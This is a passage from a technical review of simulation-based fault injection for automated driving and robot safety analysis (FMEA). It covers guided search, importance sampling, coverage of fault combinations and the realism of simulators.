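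In *Failure Identification Using Model-Implemented Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Moradi, Van Acker and Denil (2023) compared learned and random fault injection on a cruise control and an automatic emergency brake, giving both methods the same computing time. The learning agent could change the fault at every simulation step. In the longer runs, tuning the learning algorithm's settings came first and took most of the computing time.

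| System | Computing time | Faults found by agents | Largest violation | Faults found at random | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5.8 h | 10 | 118.5 | 0 | – |
| Cruise control | 114.8 h | 10 | 136.1 | 1 | 8.28 |
| Emergency brake | 5.9 h | 1 | 1.34 | 0 | – |
| Emergency brake | 155.7 h | 6 | 1.34 | 3 | 1.92 |

The shorter random campaigns had about 70,000 runs and the longer ones about 450,000. The agents clearly found more faults than random injection did. However, 20 times as much computing did not uncover more faults for the cruise control, and random injection found the worst emergency-brake fault.

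The random method was also weak because it drew a new faulty value at every step, so errors in different directions largely cancelled out, as they do with a noisy gyroscope. Holding a random value constant for several seconds would have made a stronger baseline.

The size of the violations is a poor measure of harm. The violation is the safe distance minus the actual distance to the vehicle ahead. In the cruise control, the safe distance is at most 50 metres, so if the figures are in metres, a violation of 118.5 puts the car at least 68 metres beyond the vehicle it was following. The model apparently lets one car drive through the other. An engineer who wants a severity rating would need the speed at the moment the gap reached zero.

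Moradi and colleagues point out that an agent's failure to find a fault does not prove that none exists, so an unsuccessful search does not justify writing "no effect" in an FMEA.

Guided injection has since spread beyond finished cars. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) proposes using reinforcement learning to choose which faults to inject into car chips, with a reward for each gain in coverage per unit of cost. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025), an agent injects faults while cars learn to merge onto a motorway, because random faults would mostly teach the cars to cope with minor errors. The agent chooses only the size of each error. The car that receives the error and the neighbour it misjudges are picked at random.

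### How a search distorts frequencies

A search that looks for crashes finds crashes, so the share of its runs that end badly says almost nothing about how often the fault does harm on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

weight = probability of the run in reality / probability that the search would choose it

The estimated probability of failure is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the purpose of this method as making failures artificially common, then using the weights to correct for this.

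Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brief throttle fault is very dangerous when another car cuts in and nearly harmless otherwise. A search makes 1,000 injections and puts 900 of them into cut-ins:

| | During a cut-in | Rest of the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time | 1% | 99% |
| Chance of a collision if the fault occurs | 80% | 1% |
| Injections | 900 | 100 |
| Collisions | 720 | 1 |
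| Weight of each run | 0.01 / 0.9 = 0.011 | 0.99 / 0.1 = 9.9 |
| Collisions × weight | 8.0 | 9.9 |

Without weights, the fault appears to cause a collision 72% of the time. With them, the estimate is 17.9 / 1,000, or 1.8%, which is correct for these numbers (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01). In the FMEA, the 80% collision rate belongs in the row for cut-ins, and the 1.8% belongs in the calculation of how often the fault does harm.

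The repair in this example is also fragile, because the one collision outside the cut-ins contributes more than half of the estimate. With only 100 runs, it is quite likely that this collision would not have happened, and the estimate would then have been 0.8%. If the search never injected a fault outside cut-ins, the estimate would stay at 0.8% however many runs it made. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) state in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that the estimate is unbiased only if the search has some chance of choosing every failure that can occur in reality.

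DriveFI's list does not meet this condition, because a fault that the network rejects has no chance of being simulated. The 0.16% calculated above is therefore a minimum, and it applies only to three scenarios in which every fault type is equally likely in every frame.

### Sampling crashes that almost never happen

Innes and Ramamoorthy built a search that meets the condition. In their simulation, a car drives 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h until the car in front brakes. A perception error model determines in each frame whether the following car detects the one ahead. A run counts as a crash if the gap falls below two metres.

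There were no crashes in 10,000 ordinary simulations. This is unsurprising, because the relative error of such a count is about 1/√(*Nμ*), where *N* is the number of runs and *μ* is the probability of a crash. To measure a probability of one in a million to within 1%, a tester would need ten billion runs.

Their adaptive method starts with 100 runs in which the detector behaves almost normally. Since none of these runs ends in a crash, it ranks them by how close they came to one and selects the closest, at most 5%. It then adjusts the miss probabilities to make runs like these more common, and repeats the process ten times. The adjusted probabilities depend on the gap between the cars. At long range, the simulated detector still finds the car ahead 98 to 99.9% of the time, but misses become more frequent as the gap shrinks towards the point where the car must brake. The method learns when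 to inject misses, much as DriveFI does, but it can still inject them at any moment.

The results, averaged over ten repetitions, show what the adjustment is worth:

| Method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector misses half of all frames | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detector misses half of all frames | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
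| Adaptive | 100, after 1,000 for learning | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The crude method, which makes the detector miss half of all frames, caused the most crashes but gave by far the worst estimate, because it adds misses even where they change nothing. If the real chance of a miss is 1%, each needless miss multiplies the run's weight by 0.01 / 0.5, or one fiftieth, and a run with dozens of them has practically no weight. The estimate then depends on the few runs that happened to have fewer misses. Its standard error was only 18% of its value, so it looked precise even though it was some 33 orders of magnitude below the adaptive estimate. With ten times as many runs, it rose about 18,000-fold, towards the adaptive estimate.

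The adaptive estimate has a standard error of 76%, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful, but that is enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one.

Delecki and colleagues note that worst-case searches also tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, whereas an FMEA needs all the ways in which a fault can do harm. Adaptive sampling can reduce this weakness. In one of their tests, random pushes disturb a pendulum that a controller keeps upright. All 200 ordinary simulations were safe, but their sampler found failures on both sides. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce varied failures. When each simulation takes a lot of computation, *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation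 of Black-Box Systems* (2023) suggests fitting a fast statistical model to a small number of runs and doing the importance sampling on that model.

All these methods take the real probabilities as given. Delecki and colleagues say that testers usually derive them from real-world data or expert knowledge, so the weights can be no better than the occurrence data that an FMEA team already struggles to obtain. Small mistakes in these probabilities multiply over long chains of errors. If a crash takes 20 misses in a row, a true miss rate of 2% instead of the assumed 1% makes the crash 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely.

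## Coverage and the cost of failure combinations

Almost every result so far comes from runs with one fault each, in scenarios an engineer picked beforehand. An FMEA built from such runs can have an entry in every row and still leave most of what can go wrong unexplored. Testers call the explored part "coverage", but they use the word for several different quantities, and doing many runs does not guarantee that any of them is high.

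### Four kinds of coverage

Coverage of failure modes is the share of modes in the FMEA that the tester injects at least once. Coverage of values is how much of each mode's range of values and durations the tester tries. Coverage of scenarios is how much of the vehicle's or robot's future work appears in the simulation. Coverage of combinations is the share of possible pairs or larger groups of faults that the tester injects together.

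| Campaign | Failure modes | Values and durations | Scenarios | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveFI's search | 41 faults in module outputs | One fixed value each, for one frame | 3 urban drives | None |
| Nascimento and colleagues | 6 perception errors | 20 variants, 5 probabilities, permanent or intermittent | 1 junction | None |
| Yuan and Kurdahi | Lost camera frames, bit flips in 3 modules | 4 loss rates; 1, 3 or 5 flips | 3 manoeuvres | Several flips in the same module |

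Nascimento and colleagues tried the most values and the fewest scenarios. They chose a junction partly because intersections were the most common type of road in US reports on crashes of automated and driver-assistance vehicles from 2021 to 2025, after they excluded stationary vehicles and cases without alleged injuries. This is a good reason to study junctions, but one junction cannot represent them all. Their software can combine error types, but each run had at most one. Testing every pair of variants from different types, with the same probabilities and number of runs per setting, would take about 730,000 runs, 76 times as many as they made.

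Fault injection can only show the effects of failure modes that someone has listed. None of DriveFI's 41 faults freezes an output at its last value, so even a complete search would not show the effect of a frozen distance reading.

The same gap can arise when a language model prepares the tests. In *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, a model reads written safety requirements and picks the sensors to corrupt from a list of five. In one trial, the team removed the steering angle and steering torque sensors from the list. When a requirement concerned one of them, the correct answer was to pick no sensor. That is sensible for a tool that cannot corrupt those sensors, but the campaign would still reach 100% of the listed sensors without testing the two that were removed.

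### What complete coverage would cost

The cost of pairs follows from the figures in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*: 41 fault types, 2,400 frames per urban scenario and nine minutes per run. For two different faults in the same frame, the number of runs is

(41 × 40 / 2) × 2,400 = 820 × 2,400 = 1,968,000

If the two faults can start in different frames, the tester has to pair each of the 98,400 single faults with every other one:

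98,400 × 98,399 / 2 ≈ 4.8 billion

| Injected in one urban scenario | Runs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Every fault type in every frame, lasting one frame | 98,400 | 615 days |
| Two fault types in the same frame | 1,968,000 | 34 years |
| Every single fault, with every duration from 10 to 100 frames | 9.0 million | 153 years |
| Every single fault, in 1,000 versions of the scenario | 98 million | 1,700 years |
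| Any two faults, in any two frames | 4.8 billion | 83,000 years |

Some of the 820 pairs are impossible because both faults set the same variable. For example, the throttle command can't be at its maximum and minimum in the same frame. This would rule out about 20 pairs if each variable had two faulty values, and about 60 if each had four, so the total hardly changes. These pairs become possible when the faults start at different times.

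*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tests an automated car with a pedestrian who crosses in front of it, varying only the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. Ten values of each already give 1,000 versions of the scenario. Varying the scenario or the duration of single faults therefore takes more simulation than covering all simultaneous pairs. A team that has tested 41 faults for one frame in one scenario has large gaps in its single-fault testing to fill before it turns to pairs.

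### Which combinations to simulate first

The run counts treat all pairs as equally likely, but how often two faults coincide depends on why they do. Suppose that each of two faults occurs once in 100,000 hours. The other assumptions in this table are invented too:

| Situation | Assumption | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One fault persists for many frames | No second fault needed | Up to 10⁻⁵ |
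| Common cause | One in ten occurrences has a cause that also produces the other fault | 10⁻⁶ |
| One fault disables the safeguard against the other | It stays unnoticed for 1,000 hours on average | 10⁻⁷ |
| Two independent faults coincide | Each lasts one second | 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Persistent faults should come first. DriveFI uses the term "multiple faults" for a fault that lasts 10 to 100 frames, but a single cause can produce one. After one random processor fault in that study, NVIDIA's software misclassified an object for up to eight consecutive frames, or about a second at the study's 7.5 sensor updates per second. An FMEA can treat this as one failure mode with a longer duration.

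Combinations with a common cause come next. Rain degrades the camera and the lidar together, and a failing power supply can disable several sensors. These combinations also need fewer runs than arbitrary pairs, because the faults worsen together. Ten strengths of camera fault and ten of lidar fault make 100 combinations, but ten levels of rain need only ten runs. The tester needs data on how much each level of rain degrades each sensor. The cause can then have its own FMEA row, which avoids FMEA's restriction to one failure at a time.

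Testing one fault at a time can easily miss a disabled safeguard, because each fault may be harmless alone. When the DriveFI team deleted obstacles from the perception output, NVIDIA's software handled this better than Apollo. The team attributes the difference partly to a separate free-space network, which looks for drivable space independently of the object detector. An FMEA of NVIDIA's software might therefore list "no effect" for a missing obstacle, but that holds only while the free-space network works. The obvious pair of faults to inject is a missing obstacle and a failed free-space network, but the published campaigns do not include it.

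An engineer can find such pairs by identifying, for each masked fault, what masked it. If each of the 41 faults relied on two safeguards, there would be 82 pairs to test instead of 820, and the time needed would fall from 34 years to 3.4. In the sensor fusion example, the satellite receiver and the lidar would be such a pair, because the lidar masks the receiver's error only while the lidar itself is accurate.

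The FMEA's detection rating also matters here. If a self-test found the disabled safeguard within an hour, the rate in the table would fall from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰.

Testing combinations of brief, independent faults can wait. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* allows at most two faults at once, citing ISO 26262, which normally lets engineers treat combinations of three or more independent faults as safe. This reasoning does not apply to faults with a common cause. Heavy rain, for example, can degrade the camera, the lidar and the tyres' grip at the same time.

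### Ways to cut the number of runs

An engineer can first use the system's architecture to remove pairs that appear redundant. For example, a fault that sets the throttle command to its maximum overrides any effect of a wrong speed estimate on the throttle in that frame. The pair may still matter if the wrong estimate also affects the steering, or remains in the software's record of other vehicles and causes harm later. A data-flow diagram may also leave out shared resources such as the processor. In an end-to-end network, any input can influence any output, so the architecture rules out few pairs.

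Farooqui and Sangchoolie (2023), in *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems*, suggest using a mathematical model of the system to find the risky fault settings and simulating only those. They tried this on a simple case where one car follows another along 750 metres of three-lane road without colliding or exceeding 36 m/s. They encoded the cars' behaviour for a logic solver and, separately, had a program learn a simplified model by interacting with the simulator. Both times the number of states grew too fast to handle, and the learning often never finished. They add that formal analysis at the design stage usually covers only a small part of a system and a fixed set of faults. Choosing simulations this way would therefore still miss any fault left out of that set.

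A fast, simple simulator can screen scenarios before a detailed one runs them. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator and trained a classifier to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two would agree on pass or fail. During the search for failures, the simple simulator runs a scenario only if the classifier is confident that the two simulators will agree. In the same computing time, this method found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs.

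The screening also missed failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the motorway ones failed in the detailed simulator. The two simulators had given the same result on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but mostly on runs without failures. The simple simulator detected no more than about a quarter of the failures that the detailed one found.

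The simple simulators would save less time in fault injection than they seem to. They were 1.8 to 4 times faster, which would cut 34 years to between 8 and 19. They also give the driving software the true positions of objects instead of sensor data, so a tester can't use them to corrupt the camera and the lidar together. Sorokin and colleagues searched for dangerous scenarios and injected no faults.

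Guided search saves far more. DriveFI's predictions took about 0.05 seconds per single fault. At that speed, it could check all pairs of simultaneous faults in one urban scenario in about 27 hours, but pairs whose faults can start at different times would still take over seven years. DriveFI also learned from drives with one fault at a time and predicts each variable as a weighted sum of others, so it would roughly add the effects of two faults. It could not represent a safeguard that handles either fault alone but fails when both occur.

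Injecting pairs of faults only in the 68 frames where DriveFI found critical single faults would take 55,760 runs, or about 350 days of computing. This would miss pairs that are dangerous only in frames where DriveFI found no critical single faults.

Parallel runs skip no combinations, but they only divide the waiting time by the number of machines. On 1,000 computers, the simultaneous pairs would still take 12 days and the pairs with free start times 83 years. Running several copies of real-time driving software on one computer could also slow them down and add unintended delays. Hardware-in-the-loop tests need a separate bench for each parallel run. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that their bench costs under $5,000, about a tenth of the price of a test car. At their 12 minutes per run, 100 such benches would need 164 days for the simultaneous pairs.

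### Experiments with several faults

To tell whether a pair of faults is worse than its parts, a tester has to inject each fault alone as well. If fault A ends 5% of missions, fault B ends 10%, and neither affects the other, the two together should end

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%

Only a clearly higher share would indicate that the faults reinforce each other. Few recent closed-loop experiments allow this comparison.

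*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* combines two faults on a test bench that has a model of a petrol engine and a vehicle but no learned driving software. One fault delays the engine speed signal, and the other holds the accelerator pedal signal constant. With both faults, the vehicle misbehaved between 170 and 300 seconds into the drive, except for a short recovery from 190 to 230 seconds, and the engine's temperature became unstable. The published results do not include either fault alone. The closest comparison is a delayed pedal signal, which by itself caused unacceptable engine speeds in much the same part of the drive, so the pair was not obviously worse than a single fault.

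Yuan and Kurdahi ran their bit-flip tests on a bench from *ADDT* (2025), which presents it as a platform for finding hidden faults before deployment. The car completed fewer missions as the number of flips in a module rose. This decline could occur even if the flips did not reinforce each other. If one flip ended 5% of missions, five independent flips would end about 23%. The tests did not combine faults in different modules, such as a perception error with a control error.

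Two experiments from earlier sections also involve several faults. Lambertini and colleagues gave their racing car several sensor faults at once but varied only the length of one delay, not the number of faults. The 2026 test of a network that learns how much to rely on each sensor has the right design because it corrupts the camera and the lidar both separately and together. Its result supports simulating common causes early, but it concerns two sensors that back each other up, and unrelated faults may behave differently.

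Corrupting more values does not always do more harm. In the older DriveFI campaign, the injector put random values into randomly chosen module outputs for 10 to 100 frames, and no run became hazardous. Apollo's largest distance from the lane centre rose from 0.34 metres in fault-free runs to 0.7 metres, just under the 0.8-metre limit. Holding a single output at one extreme value for the same number of frames did cause hazards. The random errors were probably less harmful because they partly cancelled out.

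### After *n* runs without a hazard

Many campaigns end with a long series of runs in which nothing happened. If each run has a probability *p* of a hazard, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The DriveFI team injected 800 random processor faults in each of three motorway scenarios and saw no hazard. The upper limit is 3/800, or about 0.4%, for each scenario, and 3/2,400, or about 0.13%, for an equal mix of the three. These limits apply to the chance that such a fault causes a hazard once it has occurred. Multiplying them by the hourly fault rate gives upper limits on hazards per hour.

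A series of fault injections can easily produce no hazards even when some faults are dangerous. If 0.16% of faults are hazardous, which is the minimum for DriveFI's urban scenarios, a tester who injects 1,000 at random has about a one in five chance of seeing no hazard. The tester could still correctly report an upper limit of 0.3% on the hazard rate, but would be wrong to report that the faults have no effect.

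The 3/*n* limit assumes that the runs are independent and drawn at random from the mix of faults, moments and scenarios the claim covers. If a simulator gives the same result each time, 1,000 repeats of one run count as one run. The limit also does not apply to runs chosen by a guided search, unless the tester weights them to correct for the selection, as in importance sampling.

Scenarios are the weakest point, because the 2,400 processor faults cover only three. The team chose these three as common driving situations, so they give no statistical upper limit on the share of motorway scenarios in which such faults are dangerous. Even if the team had drawn them at random from all motorway driving, the limit would be 63% (from the exact formula, because 3/*n* is too rough for so few).

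For pairs of faults, the limit does not depend on how many pairs exist. A tester could draw 3,000 of the 4.8 billion pairs at random and simulate them in 19 days. If none led to a hazard, fewer than 0.1% of all pairs would be hazardous, with 95% confidence. But that could still be up to 4.8 million pairs, and the ones with a common cause may occur on the road far more often than the rest. A limit on actual risk therefore requires drawing pairs in proportion to how often they occur, or simulating the common causes separately. If the manufacturer then changes the driving software, the old runs no longer count towards *n* unless someone can show that the change doesn't affect them.

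## How far the simulator can be trusted

A long series of harmless runs limits the chance of a hazard only for the simulated car. To apply the result to a real vehicle or robot, an engineer has to accept five premises:

1. The injected fault resembles one that real parts produce.
2. The simulated sensor data are realistic enough for the network to respond as it would in reality.
3. Other drivers, pedestrians and workers react plausibly.
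4. The simulated vehicle or arm moves like the real one, even near its physical limits.
5. The software runs as fast in the simulation as on the real computer.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. It distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator hides real failures, from false alarms, when it produces failures the real car would not have. In an FMEA, the severity rating is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

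### Whether the fault is realistic

As with a falsified object list, the tester only has to reproduce the values that the next component receives, not the cause of the fault. This shortcut fails if the cause has other effects. For example, a dip in the supply voltage might freeze the camera and also restart the radar, and a test that only freezes the camera would be less severe than the real fault.

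The best check is to compare the injected fault with a real one. An engineer can unplug or overheat a sensor on a bench and record its output, or replay a failure recorded in service, as the racing team did with its lost inertial data. Without such a recording, the engineer can inject several versions of the fault. If a black image and a frozen one lead to the same rating, the rating in that row does not depend on which is more realistic. The two led to very different results for the robot arm that lost its wrist camera, so that row needs real data.

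### Whether the sensor data are realistic

Testing simulated sensors requires running the same driving system on the same course in simulation and in reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) did this with a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles. The two driving systems were an end-to-end network trained on about 180,000 camera images from real laps in the first room and a modular system that found obstacles with a depth sensor.

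The study compared four set-ups without injecting any faults. One was entirely real and one was entirely simulated. In the third, called vehicle-in-the-loop, the real car moved but its software received simulated sensor data. In the fourth, called mixed reality, the software received the car's own sensor data with virtual obstacles added. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

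| Driving system | Course | Real | Simulated | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | Easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end | Hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end | New room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Modular | Easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular | Hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
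| Modular | New room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

The real and simulated cars failed in similar numbers of runs, 7 and 5 out of 29, but never on the same course. The simulation missed all seven real failures, and all five failures it produced were false alarms.

Both errors would make a fault injection campaign give misleading results. On the hard course, every simulated golden run of the end-to-end network fails, so a camera fault cannot make the result worse and would appear harmless. In the new room, every simulated golden run succeeds, so an engineer would blame an injected fault for crashes that the real car has without one.

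For the modular system on the hard course, the team traced the error to perception. When they gave the planner the obstacles' true positions, neither the real car nor the simulated one failed in eight runs, and the average distance between their paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The simulated depth sensor had made too few errors. A perception error model fitted to the real sensor could supply the missing ones.

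Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in every row, and a tester could corrupt the real images it uses, so it is promising for camera faults. But the evidence comes from three courses and one small car. The test also needs a real vehicle, which a steering fault would still send off the road.

In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 107 studies checked simulated sensors by comparing sensor data or perception results, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. They point out that better images may not change how a car drives, while a small timing error can decide whether it stops in time.

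### Whether other people react plausibly

A faulty car does things that surprise other road users, such as braking hard for an obstacle that does not exist. Suppose it does this at 50 km/h, slowing at 6 m/s², with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. The outcome depends entirely on how the simulator models the driver behind, who also brakes at 6 m/s²:

| Driver behind | Outcome |
|---|---|
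| Replays a recorded drive and never reacts | Hits the faulty car at 48 km/h |
| Brakes after 1.5 s | Hits it at 30 km/h |
| Brakes after 1 s | Stops 1 m short |
| Brakes after 0.5 s | Stops 8 m short |

Under Sini's limits between the severity classes, the same fault could be rated S3, S2 or harmless. Replayed traffic exaggerates the harm from rear-end collisions, and a simulated driver who always reacts within half a second understates it.

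Engineers can calibrate simulated drivers with recordings of real traffic, and some researchers train them on driving logs so that they respond to the car under test. These recordings contain few cars that brake for no reason, so the models are least reliable in the situations that fault injection creates. Virtual reality allows tests with real people, but only one of the 235 studies in the survey compared how people drove in real and virtual vehicles. Human reactions to robots are also hard to predict, since a worker might jump back from a swinging arm or reach in to save the workpiece.

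### Whether the physics hold near the limit

Engineers usually validate a simulator with a healthy vehicle in ordinary manoeuvres. A fault can push the vehicle into conditions where nobody has checked the simulator against reality, so simulated faults are harder to trust than simulated driving in general.

Some simulators, such as Sorokin and colleagues' simple simulator for Autoware, use a vehicle model that moves the car wherever its front wheels point, without letting the tyres slip. This is good enough for gentle driving. But if the steering sticks at full lock at 50 km/h and the car's tightest turn has a radius of 5.5 metres, the simulated turn requires a sideways acceleration of 35 m/s². Real tyres can provide about 10 m/s², so a real car cannot turn with a radius below about 19 metres at that speed. After half a second, the simulated car is 3.8 metres to the side and the real one about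 1.2 metres. The real car may also slide or roll over, which the model cannot represent.

Faults can also expose simulator errors that feedback normally hides. In the model-car study, Lambertenghi and colleagues sent the same commands to the real and the simulated car. The simulated car turned with a radius of about 0.98 metres in both directions, whereas the real one averaged 1.14 metres to the right and 1.79 metres to the left. The team suspects that the simulated car was calibrated on right turns. When a controller steered both cars along the same planned routes, their paths differed on average by only 0.07 to 0.38 metres, because the controller corrected most of the error.

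Frozen steering can no longer correct the car's path. The distance a car covers before it drifts a given amount to one side grows roughly with the square root of its turning radius. In a left turn, the simulated car would leave its lane after about 74% of the distance the real one needs (√(0.98/1.79)), so at the same speed the fault-tolerant time interval would come out about a quarter too short. This error is on the safe side, but it would not be if the real car turned more tightly than the simulated one. Checking only path following would not have revealed the problem.

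One test of the simulator is to inject the same fault into a real vehicle at low speed on a closed track, or into a scale model, and compare its movements with the simulated ones before any controller corrects them. A cheaper test is to vary uncertain values in the simulator, such as tyre grip, and see whether the fault's effect changes.

Simulations of robot arms have similar weak points where the arm touches things. When Suh and colleagues repeated their camera tests on a real arm, the results supported listing "fails its task" as a failure effect, but not "strains its joints".

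### When the fault leaks into the simulated world

Injecting a fault can make a simulation unrealistic even when its tyre and sensor models are good. *Improving Dependability of Embedded Software Systems using Fault Bypass Modeling (FBM)* (Rana, Staron and Berger, 2015) describes this problem for a miniature automated car whose speed sensor fails and outputs zero.

When an injected fault sets the speed signal to zero, a car on a real track keeps moving at its current speed. The driving software treats the car as stopped and commands full throttle, so the car accelerates. In the simulation, the part that calculates the car's movement reads the same speed signal, so the simulated car loses all its speed at the moment of injection and then accelerates from a standstill.

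Rana and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car at 40 m/s that accelerates at 5 m/s². These are the speeds and distances that follow:

| Time since the fault | Real car | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 144 km/h | 0 km/h |
| 1 s | 162 km/h, 42.5 m travelled | 18 km/h, 2.5 m |
| 2 s | 180 km/h, 90 m | 36 km/h, 10 m |
| 3 s | 198 km/h, 142.5 m | 54 km/h, 22.5 m |

If a fault sets the speed reading to zero and the simulator uses that reading to compute the car's motion at every time step, the simulated car hardly moves. The simulator then draws the next camera image from the wrong position, so the lane-keeping software steers by a view the real car would never have. An FMEA team would record that the car stops, when the real car would run away.

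Rana and colleagues propose fault bypass modelling as a remedy. The software under test receives the false value, while the simulated world continues with the true one. A failed speed sensor then changes the speed reported to the software, but not the car's speed in the simulation.

For each injection, the engineer has to decide which parts of the simulation receive the false value and which use the true state. Anti-lock brakes that use the affected sensor must receive the false value, because they would in a real car. The recorded outcome must come from the true state. If a tester freezes the position signal and then calculates the lateral error from it, a car that has left the road will still appear to be in its lane.

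Leaks of this sort are often easy to detect. Position and speed cannot jump, so a script can search the log for accelerations that no tyre could produce, such as the example car's loss of 40 m/s in a single time step. Subtler leaks, such as a slightly wrong speed, would pass this check, so the engineer has to find them by tracing which parts of the simulator read the corrupted signal.

### Software timing, real hardware and linked simulators

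A simulator can pause the simulated world while the driving software calculates, so it can hide delays that would occur on a road. These delays matter most for faults that leave little time to react. In the Twizy study, the system had 70 ms to detect a steering fault and respond. The model car's depth sensor delivered a reading every 50 ms, and its modular software took about 20 ms to process one, so waiting for the next reading and processing it could take the whole 70 ms.

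The simulator's time step also limits which faults it can represent. Sorokin and colleagues ran CARLA in steps of 150 ms for their Autoware tests. That may suit a search for dangerous traffic scenarios, but the 80 ms steering freeze from the Twizy fault list would fit inside a single step.

Of the 179 studies in the survey that try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, only two model computing time. One matches its model to measurements from a real processor, and the other deliberately adds delays. The model-car comparison does not show the effect of computing time, because the team ran the driving software on the same workstation in all four set-ups to keep the comparison fair.

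Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the real software on the real control computer and feeds it simulated inputs, as on Yuan and Kurdahi's bench, so overloads, late messages and processor faults occur as they would in the vehicle. The simulator has to keep up with real time, which limits how detailed it can be. The method also adds realism only for the components it replaces with real ones. The vehicle-in-the-loop runs used a real car but simulated camera images, and the end-to-end network failed all five runs on the hard course, as it did in pure simulation.

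Co-simulation can be used before any hardware exists. It runs several specialised simulators side by side, for instance for traffic, the vehicle's movement and its electronics, and they exchange values at fixed intervals. *Early Assessment of System-Level Safety Mechanisms through Co-Simulation-based Fault Injection* (Munaro and Muntean, 2022) links its simulators through the Functional Mock-up Interface, a standard that lets suppliers deliver a working model without revealing its contents. The framework accounts for which processor runs each piece of software and how the processors communicate, so a tester can inject faults there and look for problems such as a control loop that becomes unstable.

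A supplier may have validated a sealed brake model only for normal commands, and the engineer cannot look inside to see how it responds to abnormal ones. Exchanging values between simulators can also add delays. If two simulators exchange values every 10 ms, a command may arrive up to 10 ms late, which is a seventh of the 70 ms in the steering example.

### Runs that do not repeat

Comparing a faulty run with a golden run assumes that the two would have been the same without the fault. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant differences between CARLA runs that started from identical conditions. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes of flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail although nothing has changed. These include the physics engine,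 rounding, the order in which the computer handles events, the varying run time of neural networks and message delays.

Estimates of how common flaky tests are vary widely:

- *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1 to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure.
- *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky.
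- Amini and colleagues found flaky results to be quite common in simulated tests of driver-assistance systems, according to *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025).
- Sorokin and colleagues saw no substantial flakiness in preliminary runs of their own set-up.

Suppose a scenario ends in a collision 10% of the time without any fault. If an engineer injects a fault that has no effect and makes one fault-free (golden) run and one faulty run, there is a 9% chance that only the faulty run ends in a collision (0.9 × 0.1). Among 100 harmless faults, about nine would then be rated too severe. Engineers can address this by repeating both kinds of run and comparing the collision rates, as they would for learned systems that sometimes fail without a fault.

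The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests, which is reasonable for building a clean dataset but risky in fault injection, because a scenario that passes on some runs and fails on others is probably one where the car has little room to spare. A brief fault does the most harm there, so removing these scenarios also removes many of the critical moments that DriveFI was built to find.

Repeating a simulation does not correct an error that the simulator makes every time. The simulated end-to-end network failed on the hard course in all five runs. That result was wrong, and 500 more runs would only have made it look more certain. Physical results also vary between runs. The real car with the modular system failed in four of eight runs on the same course, so a single physical test is not enough to confirm or refute a simulated result.

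### Agreement between simulators

Physical tests are expensive, so some researchers compare simulators with one another. *Simulator Ensembles* predicts that results will be less flaky when two simulators agree. This seems plausible for random variation, but both simulators may make the same error, such as using dry-road tyre grip on a wet road.

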